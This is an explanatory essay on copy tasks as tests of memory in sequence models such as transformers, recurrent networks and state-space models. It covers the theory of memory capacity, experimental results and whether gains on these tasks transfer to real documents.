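# Copy Tasks as Tests of Memory in Sequence Models, and Whether Gains on Them Carry Over to Long Documents

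## What is a copy task, and what counts as memory in a sequence model?

A copy task is a test in which a model reads a string and must then reproduce it exactly. Researchers use such tests to measure the memory of sequence models, which are programs that take in items one after another, such as the words of a text, and produce outputs that depend on what came before. Transformers, the design behind most large language models, are sequence models. So are recurrent neural networks, which are older, and state-space models, which are newer. Both of these carry a running summary of the input forward as they read.

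Current models still fail at copying, although the task looks too easy to be informative. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, asked GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro to reproduce strings made of two symbols and to turn comma-separated measurements into a Python list. Every model failed on a substantial share of inputs that fitted easily within its limits, and accuracy often fell well below 50% on longer inputs. The researchers deliberately chose strings with many repeated stretches, where it is easy to lose one's place. Models that copy random strings accurately can still fail on repetitive ones. In *Copying Under Repetition* (2026), Qwen3.5 produced 79,984 characters when asked to copy 300 b's.

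### Tokens and next-token training

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens of thousands of entries. The designer of a synthetic test picks the vocabulary, which can be as small as the alphabet.

In ordinary training, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next at every position in a text. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that are set in training and stay fixed afterwards) to make the actual next token more probable. To write, the model outputs a token, takes that token as its next input, and repeats.

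Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Birdie*, which introduces a training method for state-space models, suspect that next-token training does little to make these models learn long-range retrieval. Nearby words are enough for most predictions, and people preparing training text usually remove repeated passages, where copying would help.

### Two ways to hold the past

A transformer uses softmax attention. For every token, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers: a key, which works like a label, a value, which holds content, and a query, which works like a search term. The output at position $t$ is a weighted sum of the values so far:

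$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} w_{t,i}\, v_i, \qquad w_{t,i} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}$$

The better the current query $q_t$ matches an earlier key $k_i$, the more of that token's value ends up in the output. The exponential amplifies differences between match scores, so one good match can take nearly all the weight. But the model has to store a key and a value for every token, so after 10,000 tokens each layer has 10,000 entries to search.

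The alternative is to compress the past into a state of constant size. Recurrent networks, state-space models and linear attention (a variant of attention without the softmax, whose sum over past tokens collapses into one table of fixed size) all do this, and fixed-state model is a convenient name for the lot. Most recent ones share the update

$$h_k = A_k h_{k-1} + B_k x_k$$

Here $x_k$ is the current token as a list of numbers, and $h_k$ is the state after the model processes that token. $A_k$ determines how much of the old state is kept and how its numbers mix, and $B_k$ determines how the new token enters the state. The model computes its output from $h_k$ and the current token, so it cannot recover information that has been lost from the state. The state size, which is how many numbers the model carries from one token to the next, stays the same regardless of the text's length.

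Gu and Dao (2023) show in *Mamba*, the paper that introduced the best-known state-space model, that when the state is a single number, their update reduces to $h_t = (1-g_t)h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$, where $g_t$ is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token. A gate of 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a gate of 1 replaces it with the new token. If the gate were 0.1 for every token, about half a percent of the original content would remain after 50 filler tokens. A gate that drops to 0 on filler can in principle keep the content indefinitely. Earlier state-space models used the same $A$ and $B$ at every step, so they could not update the state differently for filler.

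Goomba Lab's *On the Tradeoffs of SSMs and Transformers* compares transformers to databases, which store every item for later reference, and state-space models to brains, which have finite memories and are always on. The analogy is loose, as the essay notes. Many recent models combine the two, typically with three to ten state-space layers for each attention layer.

### Four small tests

| Task | What the model reads | Correct output |
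|---|---|---|
| Copy task | q f a m t, then a signal to copy | q f a m t |
| Selective copying | – – K – – – R – D –, then a signal to answer | K R D |
| Associative recall | … Harry Potter … Harry | Potter |
| Phone-book lookup | a long list that includes "John Powell: 609-323-7777", then a question about John Powell | 609-323-7777 |

The modern copy task comes from *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024), which compared transformers with fixed-state models. The input is a marker, a random string, and a second marker, after which the model must copy the string. An older form, the copying memory problem, puts a long run of blanks between a few symbols and the signal to repeat them.

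Selective copying scatters the symbols to be copied among filler at random positions, so the model cannot succeed by counting steps. Blouir and colleagues use the same name for a different task, in which the model must return the text between two given words. For example, if the text is "Birds sing in the morning" and the given words are "Birds" and "the", the answer is "sing in".

Associative recall means retrieving something from a partial cue. In Gu and Dao's example, if "Harry Potter" has appeared once in a text, the model should predict "Potter" after the next "Harry". A phone-book lookup is the same operation with many candidates and a longer answer. Jelassi and colleagues fill the book with random names and numbers, show the model two worked examples and ask for one person's number.

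Transformers have a known mechanism for associative recall, the induction head. An attention head is one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer, and Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers work together. If a text contains "Harry Potter", the first head adds information about "Harry" to the representation of "Potter". When "Harry" appears again, the second head uses that information to attend to "Potter" and raise its probability as the next token. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that one layer is not enough because the representations of "Potter" and the second "Harry" initially have nothing in common to match on. Repeating the process can copy whole passages. For example, after "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the probability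 of "sat on the mat".

Induction heads explain copying very well, and Olsson and colleagues proposed that they might also account for most in-context learning, the way a model's predictions improve as it sees more of a text. They had causal evidence for small models but only correlations for large ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the idea on 12 models by switching heads off and measuring how well each model picked up a new task from ten examples in its prompt. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads, provided the heads that also encode which task the examples demonstrate were spared. Removing the task-encoding heads did serious damage. Induction heads still mattered for Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares prediction error late and early in a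 text.

### Four things "memory" can mean

Copy tasks test a model's memory of its current input, not the memory stored in its weights. A model that completes "The capital of France is" uses its weights, which it learned in training and which don't change with what it reads. Designers of copy tasks prefer random strings because the model can't have memorized them in training.

Researchers use the word "memory" for at least four abilities of sequence models. Retention is how long a model can keep information, and capacity is how much it can keep at once. Selection is choosing what to keep, and retrieval is finding it again from a cue.

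An experiment by Jelassi and colleagues separates retention from capacity. They gave models a string and a short key taken from it, and asked for the tokens that followed the key. When the key came after the string, the model had to retain the whole string, since any part might be needed. When the key came first, the model could store the key, detect it in the string and keep only the few tokens after it. All the models were trained on strings of at most 30 tokens. The fixed-state models handled longer strings perfectly when the key came first, but did badly as soon as the strings exceeded the training length when it came last.

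Results on Mamba show the same contrast between how long a model can retain information and how much it can hold. Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model on an associative recall task with 256-token sequences and a vocabulary of 16, and it still answered perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. That task requires remembering very little. The phone-book test of Jelassi and colleagues requires remembering much more, and there the largest Mamba model (2.8 billion parameters) did worse than the smallest transformer (410 million) once the book reached about 70 entries. Jelassi and colleagues also proved that any fixed-size state eventually runs out of capacity.

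Selection matters most in a fixed-state model, which must select what to store before the query arrives. Softmax attention stores every token and can select afterward. Selection can also depend on a token's position rather than its content. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained six linear-attention designs to copy random tokens. At equal state size, all six recalled similar totals, within about 6% of plain linear attention, but they kept different parts of the string. Three designs copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, whereas plain linear attention did slightly better on the first 16. A single capacity figure hides this difference, which would matter a good deal if a document's key fact were on its first page.

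A model can fail to retrieve information that it still holds. Lindqvist and Orvieto give the example "Maya left her notebook in the kitchen before heading to work". A model could be asked "Where did Maya leave her notebook?", or it could be given the words "her notebook in the" to continue. The second prompt repeats the words that came just before the answer. On question-answering tests, prompts of this kind substantially raised accuracy for both softmax and linear attention, even though the text and the model were unchanged.

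### String-level accuracy and teacher forcing

Scores on these tasks depend heavily on the metric. String-level accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct in every token, so a 300-token copy with one wrong token counts as a failure, the same as gibberish. A model that gets each token right 99% of the time, with independent errors, will produce a perfect 300-token copy only about 5% of the time. String-level accuracy also makes progress look abrupt. In the training runs of Jelassi and colleagues, Mamba's string-level score jumped suddenly, while its score per character rose much more smoothly.

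Teacher forcing is an easier test. At every step, the examiner supplies the correct preceding tokens, regardless of what the model predicted earlier, and the model predicts only the next one. The term comes from the training of recurrent networks, and *Professor Forcing* (2016) traces it to Williams and Zipser in 1989. In real use, the model's own output becomes its input, so a wrong token affects later predictions and errors can accumulate. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) measured the effect of teacher forcing in model editing, where researchers change single facts in a trained model and test whether the change worked. Every editing method scored lower when the model had to generate its answers without teacher forcing, and the weaker methods dropped most.

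Lindqvist and Orvieto tested whether a model of about 340 million parameters, built on a linear-attention design called Kimi Delta Attention, could return numbers and long identifier codes hidden in texts of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens. When generating freely, it gave the complete correct answer 37.2% of the time, but under teacher forcing it predicted 91.9% of the answer tokens correctly. Some of the difference comes from the set-up, because the teacher-forced prompts ended in a colon and left out one of the four task variants. With the colon added, free generation reached 45.9%. Most of the rest arises because a complete answer requires every token to be correct. If errors were independent, a model with 91.9% accuracy per token would get a nine-token answer entirely right about 47% of the time.

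If a model always outputs its most probable token, teacher forcing can inflate its copy score when accuracy is averaged over tokens, but not when the whole string must be correct. A model that gets every token right when given the correct prefix would have written the same string on its own, because it would have produced that prefix itself. Teacher forcing with all-or-nothing scoring therefore gives the same result as free generation. *Copying Under Repetition* uses this combination to score its small trained models.

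Natural text creates a second problem because a language model can guess many words of a passage it has never seen from the words before them. Lindqvist and Orvieto had a linear-attention model copy passages of 4,096 tokens under teacher forcing, before any special training in copying. It got roughly half the tokens right. When they removed the original passage, so that there was nothing to copy, it still got roughly half right. A model could therefore score 50% on that test without any memory of the source.

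### From repeated strings to real documents

Few people need a model to repeat random letters, so the value of copy tasks depends on how well they represent the work people do want done, such as reading a report or following a long conversation. Suppose a report gives a budget on page 4 and revises it on page 51. Answering a question about the budget requires retrieval, but the question probably won't reuse the report's wording, and the model must also recognize that the second figure replaces the first. Copying doesn't require that last step. Summarizing is even less like copying, because the request doesn't point to any particular fact and the model has to judge what matters.

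Sustaining a character in role-play makes different demands on memory. If a character loses her brother in the first scene, the model should still keep track of that two hundred exchanges later, which requires retaining a small fact for a long time. It should also keep her voice consistent, which it can't do by recalling any single passage. A Goomba Lab essay conjectures, without an experiment, that a continuing conversation needs a persistent summary more than exact recall of every detail, and that state-space models may suit it better than transformers.

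A perfect score on a synthetic recall test does not guarantee good recall on ordinary text. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu et al., 2023) studied gated convolutions, a family of attention-free models that had solved synthetic associative recall perfectly in earlier work. On ordinary text, these models were much worse than attention at recalling things mentioned earlier. The earlier tests had used one query per input, always in the same position, and a vocabulary of fewer than 50 tokens. *Zoology* replaced them with multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which the input contains many key-value pairs and the model must recall several of them at varying positions. Gated convolutions did worse than attention on MQAR too.

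Transfer occurs when a gain on one task brings a gain on a different task that the model did not train for. For copy tasks, the questions are whether models that copy better also make better use of real documents, and whether training a model to copy makes it better at anything else.

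## Why did researchers first test memory with copying?

Researchers first used copying to study a problem in training recurrent networks. In the 1990s, these networks rarely learned to use an input that came long before the answer that depended on it. Artificial tasks made this failure easy to study because researchers could set the delay to any length.

### Why networks struggle to learn from distant inputs

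After a network gives an answer, the training algorithm works backwards through the steps and computes a gradient, which measures how much a small change in the state at each step would have changed the error. In a recurrent network this takes one multiplication per step:

$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial h_t} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial h_T} \prod_{k=t}^{T-1} D_{k+1} W^\top$$

Here $C$ is the error, $h_t$ is the state at step $t$, and $T$ is the last step. $W$ is the matrix of weights that carries the state from one step to the next, and $D$ holds the slopes of the activation function, which the network applies to each number in its state. Over 100 steps, a signal that shrinks by 10% at every multiplication falls to about 0.003% of its original size, while one that grows by 10% increases nearly 14,000-fold. A vanishing gradient gives the algorithm almost no information about how the network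 should have treated the early input, and an exploding one makes training unstable.

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, showed how hard it was to keep the error signal from vanishing. The S-shaped activation function that was common at the time has a slope of at most 0.25, so the signal tends to vanish unless some weights exceed 4. Larger weights don't help, because they push the function into its flat regions, where the slope falls faster than the weight grows. They proposed the LSTM, a recurrent network built around memory cells. A cell adds new input to its previous value, which it carries forward with a fixed weight of 1, so the error signal passes back through it without shrinking. One gate controls what enters the cell, and another controls when the rest of the network can read it.

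Hochreiter and Schmidhuber tested the LSTM on artificial problems with long delays. In the adding problem, the network reads a long list of random numbers, two of them marked, and must output the sum of those two. *LSTM can Solve Hard Long Time Lag Problems* reported that with lists of at least 1,000 numbers, the LSTM needed 853,000 training sequences on average, and then got about one in 2,560 test sequences wrong.

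The same paper contains an early warning about toy tests. Other researchers had promoted their training methods on the problem of classifying a sequence by its first element and ignoring the noise that follows. The best of six methods in one comparison needed 6,400 training sequences, and a later method needed 2,900. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber instead set the weights at random, again and again, until the network worked. This took 718 tries on average, on much longer sequences than most other researchers had used, and a network with only three weights took 22. A long delay doesn't make a task hard if many settings of the weights solve it. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber conceded that other kinds of noise or input coding might make guessing less effective.

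### The copying memory problem and its baseline

Arjovsky, Shah and Bengio (2016), in *Unitary Evolution Recurrent Neural Networks*, adapted a set-up from the 1997 work into what became the standard copying memory problem. The network reads ten symbols, each drawn at random from a set of eight, then $T-1$ blanks, then a delimiter that signals it to answer, then ten more blanks. It produces an output at every step. The correct output is a blank until the delimiter has passed, and then the ten symbols in order. With three symbols and $T = 6$, a dot for a blank and a colon for the delimiter, it looks like this:

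```
input    B A C . . . . . : . . .
output   . . . . . . . . . B A C
```

The usual score is the cross-entropy loss, which is the average over all steps of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct output. A perfect network scores 0. A network that has forgotten the symbols can still output blanks with certainty for the first $T+10$ steps, at no cost. For the last ten steps its best strategy is to give each of the eight symbols a probability of 1/8, which costs $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ per step. Its average loss is therefore

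$$\frac{(T+10)\cdot 0 + 10 \ln 8}{T+20} = \frac{10 \ln 8}{T+20}$$

At $T = 1{,}000$, this memoryless baseline is 20.79 / 1,020, or about 0.020 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). A network whose loss settles at this value has learned the task's format but nothing about the symbols.

A loss this small can be misleading. A network at the baseline gets about 99% of its outputs right, because nearly all are blanks, but it has roughly a one in a billion chance of getting all ten symbols right. The baseline also falls as the delay grows, because the loss from the same ten guesses is averaged over more blanks. A loss of 0.03 is better than guessing at $T = 500$, where the baseline is 0.040, but worse than guessing at $T = 1{,}000$.

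The "memoryless" baseline does require a little memory. The input is blank both before and after the delimiter, so a network can reach the baseline only if it remembers for ten steps that the delimiter has appeared.

### Unitary networks

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed preventing vanishing gradients by making $W$ a unitary matrix. Multiplying a vector by a unitary matrix doesn't change its length, just as rotating an arrow doesn't, so even a thousand multiplications neither shrink nor enlarge the signal. An ordinary training step would make $W$ no longer unitary, so they built it as a product of simple matrices that stay unitary whatever values their parameters take. This construction requires complex numbers.

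They proved that a network with a length-preserving matrix and a suitable activation function cannot have exploding gradients. The proof doesn't rule out vanishing ones, because the activation function can still have a slope of zero. They measured gradients after 100 rounds of training on the adding problem and found that the unitary network's gradients also decayed, though much less than the other networks' did.

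Arjovsky and colleagues compared networks of about 6,500 weights each on the copying memory problem, with delays from 100 to 500. The unitary network solved the problem quickly at every delay, while the LSTM beat the baseline only at a delay of 100.

Wisdom, Powers and colleagues (2016), in *Full-Capacity Unitary Recurrent Neural Networks*, extended the delay to 1,000 and 2,000 steps, where the original unitary network also got stuck at the baseline. They had proved that the original network's construction cannot represent every unitary matrix once the state has more than seven numbers, and they trained a version that could. With a 1,000-step delay, this version reached zero loss after about 2,000 rounds of training. With a 2,000-step delay, its loss stayed near the baseline for about 5,000 rounds and then dropped to zero.

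| Delay $T$ | Baseline loss | Solved the task | Stayed at the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.173 | Original unitary network (the LSTM beat the baseline) | – |
| 200 to 500 | 0.095 to 0.040 | Original unitary network | LSTM, simple recurrent network |
| 1,000 | 0.020 | Full-capacity unitary network | LSTM, original unitary network |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | Full-capacity unitary network | LSTM, original unitary network |

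Jing, Shen and colleagues (2016) found in *Tunable Efficient Unitary Neural Networks (EUNN) and their application to RNNs* that long delays do not require the full set of unitary matrices. They built unitary networks whose range of matrices could be widened or narrowed, and at $T = 1{,}000$ a network with a very narrow range converged faster than one with the full range. The original network's failure at that delay must therefore have had some cause other than its limited range, perhaps the particular matrices that its construction favoured.

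Jing and colleagues also tested the network on predicting the next moment of recorded speech, where the narrow range that suited copying did badly. The network's error was 63.3 at the narrowest setting, against 51.9 with the full range and 54.5 for an LSTM with more than twice as many weights. The same research group later built a successor, the Rotational Unit of Memory, and tried it on summarisation.

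The LSTM's poor results seem to conflict with the 1997 claim that it could bridge more than 1,000 steps. In *Analyzing and Exploiting NARX Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies*, DiPietro, Rupprecht et al. (2017) argue that the LSTM only slows the decay of the gradient. In the version that became standard, a forget gate multiplies the cell's content at every step, so the signal still fades over a long delay unless the gate stays almost exactly at 1. They also had an LSTM classify images of handwritten digits, reading one pixel at a time in scrambled order. Its error was 7.6% when it read all 784 pixels and 7.4% when it read only the last 200, so reading the first 584 pixels did not improve its accuracy.

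### A load of thirty bits

In the copying memory problem, a network has to remember only ten symbols. Each is one of eight possibilities and takes three bits to store, so all ten take 30 bits, which is less than a computer normally uses to store a single number in the network's state. The network has to remember the same amount whether the delay is 100 steps or 2,000.

The LSTM that failed at $T = 200$ had 40 memory cells, enough to store the 30 bits. It failed because training never found weights that would keep those bits intact. The problem therefore tests how long a network can retain information rather than how much it can store, so a network that passes it at $T = 2{,}000$ might still be unable to repeat a paragraph.

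### Using the blanks as a clock

The blanks are all identical, and their number is usually fixed throughout an experiment. While the input stays the same, the network applies the same function to its state at every step, so the state changes predictably and can encode how much time has passed. The network could therefore learn to start answering after the right number of steps without using the delimiter. It could also store the symbols in a form that becomes readable only after exactly $T$ identical steps. Neither shortcut would work on a text, where the gap between a fact and the question about it varies in length and is full of other words.

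Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Efficient Sparse Selective-Update RNNs for Long-Range Sequence Modeling*. They trained networks on the ordinary task, then replaced the blanks with random noise only at test time. The accuracy of a GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM, fell from 27.81% to about 10%, roughly what guessing would score. The accuracy of their own selective-update network fell from 85.31% to 48.56%. In that network, each unit of the state has an on-off switch and keeps its value exactly while the switch is off.

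Yin and colleagues take the GRU's drop in performance as confirmation that it relied on the blanks for timing. That may be right, but noise also enters the state and can overwrite the stored symbols, and the networks were not trained with it. Changing the number of blanks without adding noise would better isolate the effect of timing.

The selective-update network's smaller loss needs similar caution. Its switches follow a learned schedule of sine waves that depends only on the step number, so noise in the input can't disturb their timing. The network's score shows that closed switches protect a memory, but it doesn't show that the network can recognise filler and ignore it. A delay of a different length might well upset the schedule.

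### From ten symbols to 1,024 tokens

Later researchers increased the amount a model had to remember. *State-Free Inference of State-Space Models* (Parnichkun, Massaroli and colleagues, 2024) compares state-space models on a version in which the model reads 1,024 random tokens from a vocabulary of 64 and must then reproduce all of them in order. The answer starts as soon as the string ends. One of the 64 tokens serves as the blank, so the string carries about 6,100 bits, some 200 times as many as in the older problem.

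They compared their own design, RTF, with S4, an influential state-space model that predates Mamba. Each model repeats its own update at every step, but RTF defines its update by the coefficients of a ratio of two polynomials, which lets it express some updates that simpler designs can't. After training on 10,000 strings, the models scored as follows on 1,000 new ones.

| State size per channel | S4 accuracy | RTF accuracy |
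|---|---|---|
| 64 | 29.3% | 22.1% |
| 128 | 34.2% | 93.3% |
| 256 | 35.0% | 100% |
| 512 | 33.1% | 100% |
| 1,024 | 33.2% | 100% |

S4 did not improve even with a state four times as large as the one RTF used to score 100%. The state sizes are also larger than they look. Each model had 1,024 channels in each of four layers, so a state size of 128 per channel comes to more than 500,000 numbers in total, far more than 6,100 bits should require. As with the LSTM in 2016, how a model learned to use its state mattered more than the state's size. Parnichkun and colleagues note that S4 needs careful initial settings to do reasonably well on tasks like this.

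In the heavier version, every token must come out exactly 1,024 steps after it went in, so a model can pass by working as a queue, without searching for anything. RTF's update can do this directly, because a state of 256 numbers can shift each value one place per step and release it 256 steps later. Four such layers stacked give a delay of 1,024 steps. Accuracy reached 100% with a state of exactly 256 numbers, though this may be a coincidence, since it was already 93.3% with half the state.

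The two designs ranked differently on a closely related test, although both tests seem to measure how well a model can repeat its input after a delay. In this test, the model had to reproduce a random continuous signal 1,000 steps late. S4 had the lower error at every state size up to 512, and RTF did better only at 1,024.

Parnichkun and colleagues also trained small language models with the same components on Wikipedia text and measured their perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. RTF's perplexity was 26.01 with a state size of 64 and 26.32 with 256. The increase in state size that raised its copying accuracy from 22.1% to 100% did not improve its predictions on real text.

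## How much memory does exact copying need, and how do models do it?

To copy a random string, a model has to hold all the information in it. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of $D$ tokens carries $\log_2 D$ bits, so a string of $L$ tokens carries $L \log_2 D$ bits. For 300 random English letters, this is about 1,410 bits, which would fit into 45 numbers of 32 bits each. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a fixed-state model with less memory than the strings require must fail to copy most of them.

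### Why the state has to grow with the string

Suppose the model's state takes up $m$ bits, so that it has at most $2^m$ possible states. Once the model has read the string and the signal to copy, its state determines everything it writes. The state fixes the first output token, the state and that token together fix the next state, and so on to the end. Each state therefore leads to exactly one output string. If two different strings leave the model in the same state, it writes the same output for both, and at least one of the copies is wrong. So the model can copy at most $2^m$ of the $D^L$ possible strings:

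$$P(\text{correct copy}) \le \frac{2^m}{D^L}$$

There are eight three-letter strings made up of a's and b's. A model with a two-bit state has only four states, so it can copy at most four of the strings, and its best possible score is 50%. In general, a fixed-state model needs at least $L \log_2 D - 1$ bits to be right half the time on strings of length $L$ drawn from $D$ symbols. Each bit below that halves the best possible score, so a model ten bits below it can copy at most about one string in 2,000.

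The proof holds for any number of weights and any amount of computation per token, so a larger network with the same size state is subject to the same limit. The proof does assume that the string is random. English text is partly predictable and carries fewer bits per token, so a model may be able to copy more of it with the same state. The limit also applies to all-or-nothing scoring, under which every token must be right. A model with half the necessary bits could store the first half of the string and get about half the tokens right, but it would still almost never produce a correct copy.

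The same argument applies to associative recall. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, consider a model that reads a list of key-value pairs and then receives one of the keys. Running the model from its state once for each key would recover every value, so the state must contain all the values. This takes roughly $N_f \log_2 V$ bits for $N_f$ pairs and $V$ possible values. The keys don't add to this minimum, because the query supplies them. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) gives the same kind of limit for every design that erases part of a fixed-size table, adds to it and reads it with a query, whatever its rules for erasing and adding.

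Transformers need this minimum memory too, but their store of entries grows with the string. Jelassi and colleagues show that a transformer can copy using memory within logarithmic factors of the minimum. Their problem is instead finding the right place among all those entries at every step of the copy.

### Copying by matching the last few tokens

An induction head finds its place by looking for an earlier occurrence of the current token. A copier can do the same with the last few tokens it has written, and then write whatever came next in the original. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a transformer with only two layers can do this. A run of $n$ consecutive tokens is called an n-gram, and here is the procedure for the string "tomatoes" with $n = 3$:

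| Last three letters written | Match in the original | Next letter |
|---|---|---|
| none yet | (copies the first three letters by position) | t, o, m |
| t o m | **tom**atoes | a |
| o m a | t**oma**toes | t |
| m a t | to**mat**oes | o |
| a t o | tom**ato**es | e |
| t o e | toma**toe**s | s |

With $n = 2$ the procedure fails. The letters "to" occur twice in the original, once before m and once before e, and the last two letters don't show which occurrence is the right one. If the model always chooses m, it writes "tomatomatoma" and never stops, and if it chooses e, it writes "toes". Softmax attention would give both matches the same score and return an even blend of m and e.

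A repeated n-gram harms copying only when its occurrences are followed by different text. This is common in real documents. In an invoice, for example, every line may begin with the same words and end with a different price. A long run of one letter is the extreme case, since "bbb" is followed by another b everywhere except at the end. This mechanism would produce output like Qwen3.5's runaway copy of 300 b's.

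In the first of the two layers, one attention head attends only to the current token, another averages the last two tokens, another the last three, and so on. Subtraction then recovers the individual tokens. For example, twice the average of the last two tokens, minus the current token, gives the previous token. After this layer, each position has its own token as a value, the $n$ tokens before it as a key, and the latest $n$ tokens, including its own, as a query. In the second layer, a single head compares the current query with every earlier key. A full match scores $n$, and anything else scores slightly less. Multiplying the scores by a large constant makes the softmax give nearly all the weight to the full match, so the head outputs the value at that position. The first $n$ tokens of the copy have no earlier output to match, so the construction finds them by counting from the copy signal.

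This transformer copies correctly whenever the string contains no repeated n-gram. For a random string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $D$, the chance of a repeat is less than $L^2 / D^n$. With 26 letters and $n = 5$, this bound is under 0.8% for a 300-letter string and about 8% for 1,000 letters. With $n = 10$, it is under 1% even for a million letters. The network's width needs to grow only in proportion to $n$, so Jelassi and colleagues claim that a small transformer can copy strings whose length is exponential in its width.

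### What the trained models learned

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Jelassi and colleagues therefore trained transformers and Mamba models of about 160 million parameters from scratch, along with an LSTM of about 40 million, the largest LSTM they could train. The models had to copy strings of up to 300 random letters. Mamba needed about a hundred times as many training examples as the transformers, and the LSTM never learned the task. On strings of at most 30 letters, Mamba needed only ten times as many examples as the transformers, and the LSTM needed a hundred times as many.

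To test length generalisation, they trained every model on strings of up to 50 tokens until it copied them perfectly, then tested it on strings of up to 1,000. The scores of Mamba and the LSTM fell to zero almost as soon as the strings passed the training length, while the transformers' scores declined gradually.

How well a transformer copied strings longer than those it was trained on depended on its positional encoding, the way it accounts for the order of tokens. The widely used rotary encoding (RoPE) rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so the match score depends on distance as well as content. Transformers with RoPE did far worse on long strings than those with no positional encoding or with ALiBi, which subtracts a penalty that grows with distance. Hard-ALiBi, a variant that Jelassi and colleagues had designed for their proof, did best. It restricts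 some attention heads to the last few tokens and leaves the rest unrestricted. With it, a transformer trained on strings of up to 50 tokens copied strings of 1,000 almost perfectly, although its training windows were only 420 tokens long.

To test whether the Hard-ALiBi transformer had learned the n-gram procedure, Jelassi and colleagues took random strings and overwrote one stretch with a duplicate of another stretch from the same string. Duplicates of up to four tokens made little difference, but accuracy dropped once they reached five. The model's scores on ordinary random strings were also close to those of a perfect 5-gram copier. The best Hard-ALiBi model had six restricted heads, the number the proof's construction needs for $n = 5$ (one for the current token and one for each of the five before it). The matching number of heads may be a coincidence, but all of these results suggest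 that the model learned the n-gram procedure.

A transformer can also keep its place by position. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, replaced one layer of an eight-layer Mamba with a single softmax attention head. The hybrid learned to copy 50-letter strings perfectly and generalised to 100 letters. Its attention head attended to the corresponding position in the original, probably by using position information that the earlier Mamba layers had learned to provide. Such a model could copy repeated passages where an n-gram copier would lose its place, provided it can still count accurately at the new length.

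Mamba's failures in these experiments have little to do with the lower bound. The Mamba model of Jelassi and colleagues had 24 layers, a width of 1,024 and a state size of 32 per channel, so it carried at least 786,000 numbers from one token to the next. Storing a 300-letter string takes 45 numbers at 32 bits each, and storing one just past the 50-letter training length takes eight. Jelassi and colleagues also tried state sizes from 16 to 256 per channel, and 32 worked best. If memory had been the limit, the larger states should have worked better.

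They recognise this gap between theory and practice, and illustrate it with a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers, or 32,000 bits in total. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries 15.6 bits, so the state could hold about 2,000 tokens, far more than the strings in their experiments contain.

### One item for every 32 numbers

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured how much of this capacity linear attention uses in practice. They trained small single-layer models on multi-query associative recall with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and varied the state from 256 to 4,096 numbers. The models recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in the state. At a fixed state size, varying the number of parameters from 0.27 to 4.4 million made little difference, and so did most changes to how the state was split among attention heads. Accuracy fell smoothly as they added pairs, rather than dropping sharply at a limit.

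With a vocabulary of 32,768, the memory needed rose to 36 numbers per pair. This fits the theory well, because each token now carries 15 bits instead of 13, and 32 × 15/13 is about 37.

They predicted from this ratio that one layer of a language model, with a state of 131,072 numbers, could retrieve roughly 3,600 pairs. They tested this by training a single layer on gradually longer lists, up to 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. DeltaNet, a form of linear attention that replaces what it has stored under a similar key, retrieved 3,442 pairs, compared with 3,018 for plain linear attention.

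Copying cost about the same, at one token for every 30 numbers in the small models. Lindqvist and Orvieto then trained six designs, each a single layer with a state of 131,072 numbers, to copy 4,096 random tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000:

| Design | How the state forgets | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention | It doesn't | 91.4% (3,743) |
| DeltaNet | Replaces content stored under a similar key | 90.4% (3,701) |
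| Gated DeltaNet | The same, plus one decay factor per head | 88.0% (3,605) |
| Gated linear attention, head-wise | One decay factor per head | 83.7% (3,428) |
| Gated linear attention, channel-wise | One decay factor per channel | 66.8% (2,738) |
| Kimi Delta Attention | Replaces content, plus one decay factor per channel | 48.5% (1,988) |

These percentages come from an easy version of the test. The models worked under teacher forcing, and Lindqvist and Orvieto froze the state during copying so that writing the copy could not disturb the memory of the original. All six designs would almost certainly score zero on string-level accuracy.

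Linear attention's result is far below the theoretical limit, which depends on the precision of the numbers in the state. At 32 bits each, a state of 131,072 numbers holds about 4.2 million bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries 15 bits, so the state could in principle store a perfect copy of about 280,000 tokens, roughly 75 times the 3,743 that linear attention got right. At 16 bits, a common choice for running large models, the limit is half that, about 37 times what linear attention achieved. The 3,743 correct tokens contain about 56,000 bits of information, less than half a bit per number in the state, so even one bit per number would in principle have been enough.

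### Why so much of the state goes unused

Koren and colleagues offer an explanation. They simplified a one-layer Mamba to the parts it needed for recall, trained it, and worked out how it used its state. The state acts as a table with $D$ rows and $N$ columns, where $D$ is the model's width. To store a key-value pair, the layer represents the value as a list of $D$ numbers and the key as a list of $N$ numbers, multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other, and adds the products to the table. To look up a key, it multiplies the table by the key's list, which returns the right value plus a small residue from every other pair.

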